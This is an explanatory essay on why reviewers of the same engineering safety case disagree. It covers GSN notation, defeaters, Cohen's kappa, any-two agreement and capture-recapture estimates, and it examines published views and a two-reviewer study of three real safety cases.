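# Disagreement among reviewers of the same safety argument

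## What reviewers of a safety argument judge, and how their agreement is measured

An assurance case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property such as security or reliability. When the property is acceptable safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Standards and regulators call for such cases for nuclear plants, railway signalling, defence equipment, oil and gas installations and cars. Developers of novel systems such as autonomous vehicles also write them, because older assurance methods fit those systems badly. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an air traffic control system, whose case may run past 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents.

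A reviewer then has to read the case and judge whether it is good enough. Two competent reviewers can find different flaws in the same case and have different degrees of confidence in it. How much they disagree depends partly on which of their judgements one compares and how one measures the disagreement.

### A small argument

Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear regulator, use a guide called *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), which distinguishes between claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be shown to be true or false. Evidence is the facts supporting it, such as test results or operating records. The argument explains why that evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish the claim.

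In an invented safety argument for a hospital infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, the top claim is that the pump does not deliver a harmful overdose. Two sub-claims support it. The first is that the control software keeps the motor at or below the prescribed speed, and the second is that a separate cut-off stops the motor if it turns too fast. A software test report supports the first, and a bench test of the cut-off supports the second.

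Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the early 1990s, is the most common way to draw such an argument. The pump case would look roughly like this, with square brackets for rectangles, slashes for a parallelogram and round brackets for circles:

```
      [G1: The pump does not deliver a harmful overdose]
                              |
                              v
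      / S1: Argument over the two protections against /
      /     excessive motor speed                     /
                 |                        |
                 v                        v
   [G2: The software keeps      [G3: The cut-off stops
    the motor at or below        the motor if it turns
    the prescribed speed]        too fast]
                 |                        |
                 v                        v
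   (Sn1: Software test          (Sn2: Cut-off bench
    report)                      test report)
```

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) calls the rectangles goals (the claims), the circles solutions (references to evidence) and the parallelogram a strategy, which describes how the sub-claims relate to their parent claim. The standard comes from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body.

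The lines between G1 and its two sub-goals mean that if G2 and G3 are both true, G1 is true. Nothing in the drawing gives a reason to believe this, since S1 only describes the split. In the pump case it is false as it stands, because gravity can push fluid down the line while the motor is stopped, or a nurse can hang a bag at ten times the intended concentration. Both sub-claims stay true and the patient still gets an overdose. Perhaps the author knew of a clamp and a barcode check that deal with these problems, and thought them too obvious to write down. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group calls such gaps "leaps of faith" and gives the example of an argument about a factory press that goes straight from a safety cage around the drive belts to the claim that the press is acceptably safe.

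The author could add an assumption, drawn in GSN as an oval marked "A", stating that excessive motor speed is the only way to cause an overdose. Reviewers could then challenge the missing premise directly, though stating it would not make it true. The other common notation, Claims Argument Evidence (CAE), has similar elements. ONR notes that people use "argument" in CAE to mean either the chain of sub-claims or the extra reasoning that justifies each link in the chain. In the second sense, the pump case is missing an argument linking G2 and G3 to G1.

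A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. An incident report of an actual overdose would rebut G1 directly. The gravity problem undercuts the inference, because it means the premises can be true and the conclusion false. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group illustrates undercutting with a car travelling at 80 mph. The driver seems to be breaking the speed limit until one learns that the road is private. The group concedes that someone can in theory always find another undercutting defeater, because assurance arguments are inductive and never establish their conclusions with certainty. A reviewer therefore has to decide when to stop looking, and two careful reviewers may stop at different points.

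### Who reviews, and what a gate is

The first reviewers are usually the author's colleagues. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners. All of them had used peer or independent review, and 16 had been reviewers, eight auditors and five approvers. Colleagues know the system well, which helps them check facts but also makes it easy to miss a gap like the one in the pump case.

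Independent safety assessors must make their judgement separately from anyone who designs, develops or operates the system, according to the definition in the ISA Working Group's *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011). In its later *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), the group, which several British engineering institutions support, lets the client comment on the assessor's report but not veto it. It also asks assessors to examine more strands of the argument, and to follow each one further, where the possible harm is greater. More rigour gives a better chance of finding an error but costs more. When assessors' lists of errors are compared, they can therefore differ simply because one assessor had time to read further.

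Regulators and other authorities are usually the last to review a safety argument. In aviation, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority publishes a phased method, *Assessment of Change Safety Cases*, for authorities that assess changes to a service. In British defence, according to the Ministry of Defence, projects use the safety case to make submissions to the authorities that grant safety approvals. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) suggests that its inspectors ask whether the set of claims is complete, whether adequate evidence supports every bottom-level claim of interest, and whether the overall structure provides adequate confidence. These questions are sensible, but they include no threshold for "adequate", so each inspector has to set one.

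A gate is a review whose verdict decides whether a system may proceed to its next stage or into use. ONR considers it important that a satisfactory safety case exists before certain stages of a nuclear project begin, and lists design, construction, commissioning, operation and decommissioning. A colleague's comments on a draft are not a gate, because the author can dispute or ignore them and carry on. Staged reviews before the gate help find problems early, but they seldom settle whether the safety case will be accepted. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group observes that those responsible for acceptance often cannot confirm an interim conclusion, and that the most an author can hope for then is a "non-negative" response.

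### Defects, confidence and the verdict

A review can produce three things:

- a list of defects, meaning flaws in the argument or its evidence such as a missing premise or an ambiguous claim;
- a level of confidence that a claim in the case is true, in words or as a probability;
- a verdict to accept the case, reject it or return it for more work.

Reviewers can agree on one of these three judgements and disagree on another, for example by finding the same defects but having different confidence in the top claim. Suppose reviewers A and B of the pump case each report one defect, the gravity problem. A puts the probability of the top claim at 95%, knowing that pumps of this type come with a clamp. B has seen clamps left open on busy wards and puts it at 70%.

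Suppose instead that both reviewers settle on 90%. A accepts the case because the new pump replaces a worse one, but B returns it because 90% seems low for a machine that can kill. Or suppose A rejects the case over gravity and B rejects it over an out-of-date test report. Comparing only their verdicts would show full agreement, even though neither noticed the other's point.

In practice, too, confidence seems only loosely connected to the verdict. Only six of the 19 practitioners interviewed by Diemert and colleagues described using the results of a confidence assessment to support a decision to deploy. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. Ten had trouble interpreting numerical results. For example, it may be unclear whether a result of 0.82 is enough to deploy, or whether 0.87 would be. Nine worried that different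 people arrive at different results, and one asked "then who do we trust?" after imagining two analysts entering quite different numbers.

### Cohen's kappa, for verdicts

The simplest measure of agreement on verdicts is the share of cases on which two reviewers gave the same one. The trouble is that two reviewers who accept most of what they see will often agree even if neither has read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

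$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance if each reviewer accepted cases at random, at their own overall rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

As an invented example, let two reviewers each judge the same 100 cases.

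| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| A rejects | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 acceptances and 15 rejections, so $p_o = 0.75$. By chance, both would accept in $0.75 \times 0.70 = 0.525$ of cases and both would reject in $0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.075$, so $p_e = 0.60$. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.75 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.375$$

Chance alone would account for 60 agreements, and the reviewers reached 15 of the 40 further agreements possible, which gives a kappa of 0.375. On a common scale reproduced in Lewis and Sauro's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, this is "fair" agreement (0.21 to 0.40), one step below "moderate". The labels are conventions, and the same kappa might be tolerable for comments on a draft but worrying at an approval gate.

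Small samples make kappa imprecise. In an example from Lewis and Sauro, two raters judge 50 items and agree on 80% of them. Kappa is 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.86, so the data are consistent with anything from fair to almost perfect agreement.

Kappa can also be low when raw agreement is high. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners rated 60 eyes "yes" or "no". They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but 52 of those agreements were "yes" and only one was "no", and kappa was 0.18. The paper then rearranges the data so that the 53 agreements split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", with the same number of disagreements, and kappa rises to 0.77. Kappa rises because chance agreement, $p_e$, falls from about 0.86 to about 0.5.

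Safety reviews could easily run into this. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) explains that the effect appears when raters put most items into one class. By the time a case reaches a regulator, its worst faults may be gone, so nearly everything passes. If the invented table had both reviewers accepting 88 cases, both rejecting 2, and each alone accepting 5, raw agreement would rise to 90% and kappa would fall to about 0.23. The lower kappa would not show that these reviewers are worse than the first pair. The sample has so few rejections that it gives very little information about whether they would reject the same cases, which is probably what one most wants to know. A study that reports kappa should therefore report the whole table as well.

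### Any-two agreement, for lists of defects

Kappa requires a fixed set of items that both reviewers judged. Reviewers who list defects have no such set. They report what they found, and nobody can count the defects they both missed, so the bottom right cell of the table has no meaningful value. Calculating the percentage of all defects that each reviewer caught does not help either. MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* points out, for faults in software interfaces, that the true total is never known, and that a lone evaluator always scores 100% if the number found is used as the total.

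Usability researchers met this problem early, and in 2003 Hertzum and Jacobsen proposed any-two agreement to deal with it. This measure is the number of defects both reviewers found divided by the number at least one of them found, or $a/(a+b+c)$, where $a$ is the number of shared defects and $b$ and $c$ are the numbers that only one reviewer found. In an example from Lewis and Sauro, one evaluator of an interface listed 14 problems and another listed 17, with 10 in common, so any-two agreement was 10/21, or 48%. Putting the same data into the kappa formula, with a zero in the empty cell, gives about −0.32. That would mean the two evaluators agreed less than chance predicts, which is absurd for people who shared 10 findings. With more than two reviewers, any-two agreement is averaged over all pairs.

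The measure has weaknesses of its own:

- Somebody has to decide when two comments describe the same defect. "Gravity flow not considered" and "G2 and G3 do not cover all causes of overdose" might count as one defect or two, and a generous matcher will report more agreement than a strict one.
- Lists of unequal length pull it down. If A reports 4 defects and B reports the same 4 and 16 more, any-two agreement is 20%, although B confirmed everything A found.
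- A spelling mistake counts as much as a missing hazard, unless the researchers sort the defects by severity first.
- Nobody has published a standard error for it, according to Lewis and Sauro, so it is hard to tell how much a figure from a few reviewers would move in a repeat of the study.

If reviewers instead work through a fixed checklist and mark each link in the argument as sound or unsound, both have judged the same items, so kappa can be used again. Neither measure suits confidence stated as a probability, where it is natural to report the spread, such as the difference between the highest and lowest figures that reviewers gave for the same claim.

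All of these measures assume that reviewers worked alone before comparing notes. Diemert and colleagues show how much this matters, though their example is the coding of interview transcripts rather than the review of a safety argument. Two analysts labelled each passage separately and then met to discuss it. They measured agreement by dividing the number of labels they shared by the number of distinct labels either had used, a calculation closely related to any-two agreement. On detailed labels, their agreement averaged 57% before discussion and 97% after it. The second figure may well reflect a better understanding of the transcripts, but it doesn't measure how closely two independent readers would agree.

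### The same reviewer twice

A difference between reviewers is hard to interpret without knowing within-reviewer consistency, which is how closely one reviewer repeats the same judgement when shown the same item again. People judge differently when tired, or after reading a particularly bad case, so some of the apparent disagreement between two reviewers would also appear if one of them judged the same item again a month later.

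Two reviewers with identical standards can still disagree because each is sometimes inconsistent. Suppose that on each reading, each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of departing from the verdict they would normally give. If one reviewer reads the same argument twice, the two verdicts match when both are normal or both are departures, which happens with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. The same calculation applies to two different reviewers, so they will disagree on 18% of cases.

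How to interpret the 75% agreement in the invented table depends on how consistent each reviewer is. If each reviewer repeats 82% of their own verdicts, most of the 25% disagreement reflects that inconsistency, and clearer instructions about standards would remove little of it. If each repeats 98%, nearly all of the disagreement comes from some stable difference between A and B, and one can look for its cause.

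It is hard to measure how consistently a reviewer judges the same argument twice. A reviewer who remembers the first verdict will tend to repeat it, and so appear more consistent than they are. When reviewers list defects, the bias can go the other way, since a second reading of a long case often uncovers new ones. But a study that shows each argument to each reviewer only once cannot separate disagreement between reviewers from inconsistency within each reviewer.

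## Three views of what disagreement between reviewers means

Engineers draw three different lessons when two competent reviewers keep disagreeing about the same safety case. The first is that the author left too much of the reasoning unwritten, so each reviewer filled the gaps in their own way. The second is that no author could have written all of it down, so a second reviewer is useful because they notice different things. The third, and most sceptical, is that nobody has shown that either reviewer's verdict is strongly related to safety, and that somebody should test this before approvals depend on such verdicts.

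The people who hold these views wrote mostly about how much confidence a case deserves and only in passing about why reviewers disagree, so we have to infer part of what they would say about disagreement.

### The argument leaves too much out

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI, a research institute in California, argue in detail for explicit reasoning. The slogan of their approach, Assurance 2.0, is "simplicity through rigor". In ordinary assurance cases, authors can connect claims in any shape they like. Bloomfield and Rushby think tighter rules make it clearer what an author has to show and what a reviewer has to check, even though rigour usually means more work.

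In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set out rules for writing a safety argument. The author builds the argument from five kinds of step and writes a justification for each step. Every step has to be deductive, so that if the sub-claims are true, the parent claim must be true. If the sub-claims only make the parent claim likely, they conclude that the step is a fallacy or that a sub-claim is missing.

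The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group treats assurance arguments as inductive, so it doesn't require deductive steps. Deductive steps still leave the conclusion uncertain, because the premises are only plausible. But they turn doubt about a link in the argument into doubt about a stated premise, which two reviewers can both point to.

In the pump case, the author would have to state the missing premise about motor speed in a side-claim, which records the condition that makes a step valid. The author would then have to support the premise, perhaps with evidence that a competent team carried out a hazard analysis, or label it as an assumption. An author who tried to support it would probably discover the gravity problem before any reviewer did. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, observe that such conditions are often the main source of remaining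 doubt.

The author treats evidence similarly, first stating what a test or analysis measured and then, in a separate step, what the measurement means for the system. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with a table of bullet holes in American aircraft that returned from missions in the Second World War. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engines 1.11. The data came only from aircraft that survived, so they show where an aircraft can take damage and still get home, and the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes. Two reviewers reading that table might disagree about whether to armour the fuselage or the engines, and not know why until someone writes down which aircraft the figures describe.

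Reviewers' doubts go into the case too. Anyone with a concern attaches a defeater to the claim or step they suspect. Until someone answers it, the claim under attack and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. If the doubt is right, the author has to change the argument and perhaps the device. Otherwise, the author records why the doubt was wrong, and the exchange can stay in the case, where later assessors may find their own questions already answered.

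Reviewers A and B differed in their confidence in the pump because A relied on the clamp and B had seen clamps left open. In an Assurance 2.0 case, gravity flow would appear as a defeater, the clamp as the answer to it, and the open clamps as a defeater to that answer. A may never have thought about open clamps, and B may not know how the new clamp works. With these points in the case, they would at worst disagree about how often nurses leave one type of clamp open, which someone can count.

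Vague words can also hide a disagreement. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961, in which people understood "fair chance" differently. They take this as one reason to sometimes state confidence as a number. They also warn against relying too heavily on numbers. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were worried about the space shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too optimistic.

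Bloomfield and Rushby call the aim of this process indefeasible confidence. The author and reviewer can stop when they are confident that no overlooked or unresolved doubt could change the decision. Some doubts can stay as residual doubts if their combined risk is small. For example, if people have to check the warnings that a software analysis tool could not settle, ten warnings might be acceptable but a hundred might not. Two careful reviewers following this rule would at least be trying to stop at the same point. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend that evaluators finish with a "sentencing statement", which describes their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision. Readers could compare two reviewers' statements to see where they diverged.

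Bloomfield and Rushby accept that people still have to decide whether each written justification is convincing. Their software can check whether the argument is coherent, but not whether a justification is good. They call the reviewer's task straightforward, in that it is clear what to do, but not easy.

It is also unclear how much doubt is too much. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about the misuse of advanced AI for cyber attacks. One claim is that incident monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day, but there is a defeater against the evidence for it. For the sake of the exercise, the authors assume that the remaining doubt is minor and concerns only how quickly monitoring detects an attack. A reviewer who thought late detection was nearly as bad as none could reasonably have rejected that assumption. The authors conclude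 that Assurance 2.0 provides a framework but leaves practitioners to propose the thresholds. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every part of a safety case and still disagree on whether it justifies enough confidence.

Recorded doubts help only if other people can use them. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, surveyed 46 papers and concluded that engineers describe defeaters inconsistently and often leave the justification for them implicit. One of their examples is the claim that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions, with the defeater "Unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". This wording leaves open which altitudes are meant, how likely the problem is, who raised it and what would settle it. Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card with fields for such details, including the expertise of whoever raised the doubt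 and the exchange that followed. They tried the card on two case studies and left user studies for later. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that the practical handling of defeaters needs further evaluation. So far, then, the claim that explicit reasoning narrows the gap between reviewers rests on how the method is supposed to work.

### Part of the judgement can't be written down

Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, also wants explicit arguments but doubts how much they can achieve. A regulator may have test results, proofs about parts of the software, a record of how the developer worked and some guesses about the conditions of future use. The regulator has to use all of this to make one decision about whether the system is safe enough to operate. For the most demanding applications, no single kind of evidence is enough, and there is often no sound science on how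 to combine the different kinds.

An expert fills the gap from experience and may not know which rules they applied. Strigini points out that if the expert could state those rules in full, the case would rest on them, other experts could examine them, and nobody would need to appeal to judgement.

Even a rigorous argument depends on judgement somewhere. Every justification relies on further statements, which a reader could also ask the author to justify, so at some point the author has to rely on the reader accepting a statement without further argument. Nobody minds when that statement is a line of easy arithmetic, but Strigini notes that there are grey areas, where some people think judgement is sufficient and others want an explicit argument. This is probably the best explanation of why disagreement might survive in a carefully written case. One reviewer asks for a justification that another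 doesn't think is needed. If the author supplies it, the same question arises about the statements it relies on.

Strigini tried to make expert judgement explicit with Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that a computer can combine. Small networks helped Strigini and others find mistakes in their own arguments. But users thought they understood diagrams whose formal meaning they had misread, they tended to build models too complex for them to check, and results that everyone knew to be untrustworthy still affected decisions. A very explicit safety case could create new disagreements in the same way, if each reviewer misunderstands a different part of it. Bloomfield and Rushby share the worry about size, and they address it by keeping detailed technical analyses in separate documents that the argument cites.

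If some of the relevant knowledge stays in people's heads, another reviewer can add something that rewriting the argument would not. Practitioners seem to act on this. All 19 practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed used peer or independent review, and one favoured open discussion between several reviewers and the authors. In such a discussion, B can mention the open clamps and A can ask how often that happens, even though nobody foresaw that the case should cover them.

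On this view, a small overlap between two reviewers' lists of defects is partly good news. If A and B each find ten genuine defects and share eight, the author learns of 12 defects, but if they share only two, the author learns of 18. However, a small overlap also suggests that many defects remain unfound. If the reviewers work independently and every defect is equally easy to find, sharing two out of ten means that each catches about a fifth of the defects. The total would then be about 50, with about 32 that neither has found. The estimate is crude, since some defects are much easier to spot than others, but it gives a reason to bring in a third reviewer.

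One practitioner also told Diemert and colleagues that people rely too much on peer review. Twelve of the 19 interviewees had used defeaters, and one reported finding about 25 new problems, but there was no clear rule for when to stop looking. Nine questioned how far to trust a confidence assessment. Everyone interviewed used review, but that is only weak evidence that review works.

Strigini does not recommend simply trusting experts, either alone or in groups. Psychologists have documented many ways people misjudge probabilities, including people with training in the subject. Some experts are routinely quite good, but we can't assume in advance that a particular expert is. Strigini would want an argument that the expert's experience fits the problem and that they have a record of accurate judgement in similar circumstances. Safety cases don't commonly include such an argument, according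 to Strigini.

Discussion among reviewers also has risks. According to Strigini, people can anchor on even a weakly supported opinion and revise it too slowly when new experience arrives. Decision makers can also end up more confident than the technical experts whose analysis they are using. Discussion may therefore bring reviewers closer to agreement without making them more accurate, which seems a good reason for them to write down their findings before they meet.

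A similar limit applies to extra reviewers. Strigini suggests building several separate arguments from different parts of the evidence, to protect against a hidden flaw in any one of them. Several reviewers should give the same kind of protection, but only if they make different mistakes, and two software engineers with the same training might both overlook the effects of gravity.

### Nobody has shown that verdicts track safety

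Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, of NASA's Langley Research Center, looked at the matter from the side of evidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 proposed ways of calculating how much confidence an argument deserves. They found that many of these can give implausible results, but their more general point concerns who has to prove what:

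1. Several of the proposals are meant to help decide whether a critical system may go into service.
2. Whoever proposes a technique for that purpose has the burden of showing that it works.
3. Proposers usually offer a worked example in which the answer looks plausible, and one plausible answer can't show that the technique is right in most cases.
4. To show that it does better on average than the alternatives, one needs controlled experiments or historical studies.

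Only two of the 12 techniques had any empirical assessment. One was an experiment with 31 Master's students, and the other was a survey of 21 safety experts who watched a presentation and answered questions. Thirteen of the experts agreed that the approach would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence, and the other eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Graydon and Holloway reply that nobody knows whether these experts can judge accuracy, since the experts had no data on it either.

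That study was about calculations, not ordinary review, but the reasoning applies fairly directly to review as well. Regulators have relied on expert reviewers for decades, and many practitioners value peer review. Like the survey, this shows that experienced people find the practice sensible. They could share the same mistaken view for a long time, because they seldom learn how safe a system was.

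Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests for a confidence method, and all three make sense for reviewers too:

- Repeatability. People who apply the method to the same argument should get similar results, or else it isn't measuring confidence. Passing this test proves little, though. A method that always reports "medium" is perfectly repeatable.
- Insensitivity to expected variance. Different authors will write different arguments for the same system. If all of these are acceptable and the results still differ a lot, the method may be responding to the writing more than to the system.
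- Predictive power. Systems with high assessed confidence should have fewer accidents and incidents.

By this standard, disagreement between reviewers is evidence against review as a way of measuring anything, and agreement is only the first requirement. Measures such as kappa and any-two agreement can help with the first two tests, but not with the third.

The third test is very hard to run because, as Graydon and Holloway note, accidents are rare and safety arguments are generally confidential. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the systems that reviewers accept with high confidence later have a serious accident, compared with 2% of those they accept reluctantly. A study would need roughly 2,300 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing can't replace accident records for airliners either, because their most serious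 failures must be rarer than about one in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about 115,000 years.

The historical record would also be biased, because it would contain only systems that somebody accepted. And if a reviewer's objection leads to a repair, the repair may prevent the accident that would have proved the reviewer right. Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can plant a known flaw in an argument and see who finds it, although finding planted flaws is a different skill from predicting accidents.

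Somebody has to decide whether a system may operate, so one could argue that an untested method is better than none. Graydon and Holloway consider this defence for calculations and reject it, because people can trust a number more than an equally untested opinion in words. Their reply is less effective against review itself, because human judgement is what a regulator still has without a formula, and there is little to replace it. The reasonable version of the demand is probably to keep reviewing, run the studies alongside, and be careful about how much to rely on a verdict in the meantime.

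Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, apply the same standard to language models that write arguments or propose defeaters. They think the studies published by May 2025 had not shown that these uses work. They also want experiments on how well people supervise a model's output, because this is a different task from writing or reviewing an argument oneself and nobody yet knows how good people are at it. Finally, they want the models compared with simpler alternatives, such as giving human reviewers a checklist of common defeaters.

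Graydon and Lehman also question defeaters in general. Some published examples are just things that can go wrong with the system, such as a power failure, which ordinary safety analysis ought to find anyway. They therefore ask how much the search for defeaters adds to that analysis, and at what cost. Assurance 2.0 offers a partial answer, since Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to hazards that threaten the argument rather than the system. In the pump case, gravity flow is a hazard, and "the hazard analysis considered only the motor" is a defeater. It would take an experiment to show whether reviewers who look for defeaters of this kind catch more than a good hazard analysis would.

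### Where the views part

The positions overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby keep human judgement at the centre of their method, and Strigini wants both explicit arguments and empirical research on how often safety cases prove accurate. What remains between them comes down to a few questions:

- How large is the disagreement? If two reviewers of a well-written case found nearly the same defects and reached nearly the same confidence, there would be little to explain.
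- What causes it? If Bloomfield and Rushby are right, most disputes should trace back to a missing premise, an undefined term or a doubt that nobody recorded. If Strigini is right, many should survive after the author has supplied all of these, because reviewers differ in what they will accept without further argument.
- Does explicitness reduce it? The natural test is to give reviewers the same argument with and without the extra justifications. The result could be mixed, since a longer text offers more sentences to object to, and lists of defects might spread out even while verdicts move together.
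- Does pooling repair it? That depends on whether reviewers make different mistakes, and on whether discussion draws out what each of them knows or just spreads the opinion of whoever speaks first.
- What can a verdict then support? In Assurance 2.0, acceptance means that the reviewers are confident no remaining doubt could change the decision. For Strigini, the weight of that confidence depends on the record of the people who hold it. By the standard of Graydon and Holloway, until someone has compared such verdicts with what happened afterwards, acceptance shows only that the reviewers found the case convincing.

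## Whether reviewers find the same defects

Measuring how far reviewers' lists of defects overlap requires two people to read the same safety case separately and publish both lists. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) did this for three real safety cases in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Their aim was to collect examples of bad reasoning, which they suspected was common in safety arguments.

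### Two readers and three safety cases

The team found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without expert knowledge of the field could follow:

- The RVSM case comes from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. It supports a plan to reduce the minimum vertical distance between aircraft, so that more of them fit into the same airspace. The reviewers read only the GSN version of the argument, which takes up nine pages.
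- The Whole Airspace case, also from Eurocontrol, is a preliminary study of how one might argue that all the airspace of the member states is safe under a single air traffic organisation. The reviewers read its main GSN diagrams, which fill two pages.
- The Opalinus Clay case argues that a clay formation in Switzerland is stable enough to store radioactive waste safely for at least ten million years. It consists of 22 pages of bulleted text.

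Two of the authors, called reviewers A and B in the paper (not the invented pair in the pump example), read each case alone. Each highlighted any reasoning that seemed faulty and wrote a short note explaining the problem. They then merged their notes and agreed on which ones identified a fallacy. One had found 15 defects and the other 18, and 29 of these were distinct, so both must have found the same four.

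| | RVSM | Whole Airspace | Opalinus Clay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A listed | 15 | 10 | 3 |
| Reviewer B listed | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| Distinct defects after discussion | 29 | 14 | 2 |
| Found by both | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Any-two agreement | 14% | 29% | 0% |

These figures are low. Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers only to get a fuller list of defects, not to measure consistency, but they call the disparity significant.

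The two did agree on some things. In the Whole Airspace case, both noticed that a region-by-region argument does not cover what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to another in the next region. Each region could follow its rules while the airspace as a whole was unsafe. The pump case has the same kind of gap, where two true sub-claims together do not establish the top claim.

The reviewers also agreed that the Opalinus Clay argument was the most convincing of the three, even though any-two agreement on it was zero. Reviewer A had three complaints about it and later withdrew one, and B had none. Any-two agreement is not very informative when the lists are this short, because two reviewers who both think a case is nearly faultless will score 0% if one makes a single complaint and the other makes none.

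The 14% for the RVSM case requires more careful interpretation. Sixteen of the 29 defects were instances of "using the wrong reasons", which means supporting a claim with premises that do not bear on it. For example, the case offers four premises for its claim that there is sufficient evidence that the design of the flight crew training is valid. Three of them state only that somebody has specified parts of the training, which does not show that the training is good.

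Fifteen of those 16 instances concerned one inference that recurs in the argument. Reviewer B flagged it every time, while Reviewer A flagged it the first few times (four, if the totals are right) and then decided to ignore it. These four instances are the only defects in the RVSM case that both reviewers listed.

So the figure depends heavily on how one counts a repeated mistake:

- Counting every flag as the reviewers made it gives 4 shared defects out of 29, or 14%.
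- Counting the repeated inference as one defect leaves A with 12 defects and B with 4. They share one out of 15, or 7%.
- Assuming that A would have flagged all 15 instances if asked to gives 15 shared defects out of 29, or 52%.

All three calculations use the same reviewers' opinions. The second seems the most natural measure of what an author would learn from the two reviews, since the author would presumably fix the repeated inference everywhere once somebody pointed it out. By that count, the only defect both reviewers found in nine pages of diagrams was one mistake that the argument made 15 times.

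For example, each reviewer found two ambiguous passages in the RVSM case, but none in common. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that the two had trouble agreeing on which language was ambiguous. That may be right, but they could also have agreed on what was ambiguous and noticed different passages. If the diagrams contained ten equally noticeable ambiguities and each reviewer happened to spot two, there would be a 62% chance of no overlap. In the Whole Airspace case, A again found two language problems, and both were among the six that B found.

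The study is also limited by having only two reviewers, who co-wrote the paper and expected to find fallacies. They were not experts in air traffic or nuclear waste. They judged the form of the arguments rather than the safety of the systems, and did not sort the defects by severity. A knew more about logic than B, which may be why A found more kinds of fallacy. If a regulator's inspectors worked from a shared guide and had the full case and its evidence, their findings might overlap more or less than A's and B's did.

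### How many defects both reviewers missed

The previous section used the overlap between two invented lists to guess how many defects neither reviewer had found. This method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to estimate animal populations, such as the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

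With reviewers, A's list is the first catch and B's is the second. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the lengths of the lists, $m$ the number of shared defects and $N$ the unknown total. If B finds defects on A's list at the same rate as any others, then $m/n_A = n_B/N$, and so

$$N = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m}$$

For the RVSM case this gives 15 × 18 / 4 = 67.5, which would mean the reviewers missed more than half of the defects. For the Whole Airspace case it gives 10 × 8 / 4 = 20, six more defects than the reviewers found. For Opalinus Clay the formula gives no answer because it would divide by zero.

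The RVSM estimate is sensitive to the number of shared defects. It would be 90 with three and 54 with five. The repeated inference has an even larger effect. Counting it once gives an estimate of 12 × 4 / 1 = 48 distinct defects, of which the reviewers found 15. If A had flagged every instance, the estimate would be 26 × 18 / 15, or about 31, and the reviewers would have missed only about two. The same two reviews can therefore support the conclusion that the reviewers found nearly every defect or that they found less than a third.

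The formula also assumes that every defect is equally easy to find, which is surely false. Both reviewers tend to find the obvious defects, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose a case has 10 obvious defects that everyone finds, and 40 subtle ones that each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding. Each reviewer would list about 14 defects, with 10 or 11 on both lists, and the formula would give about 19 when the true number is 50.

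Differences in the reviewers' strengths have the opposite effect. If A mostly finds gaps in logic and B mostly finds vague wording, their lists overlap little even when together they have found nearly everything. The Whole Airspace case shows signs of this. A found two problems of language and eight other problems, while B found six problems of language and two others. Applying the formula to each group separately gives 2 × 6 / 2 = 6 problems of language and 8 × 2 / 2 = 8 others. The total is 14, which is the number they found, whereas the single calculation gave 20.

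False alarms also raise the estimate, because a mistaken complaint makes one reviewer's list longer and the other reviewer probably won't share it. Strict matching raises it as well, when the person comparing the lists counts two descriptions of the same defect as two defects.

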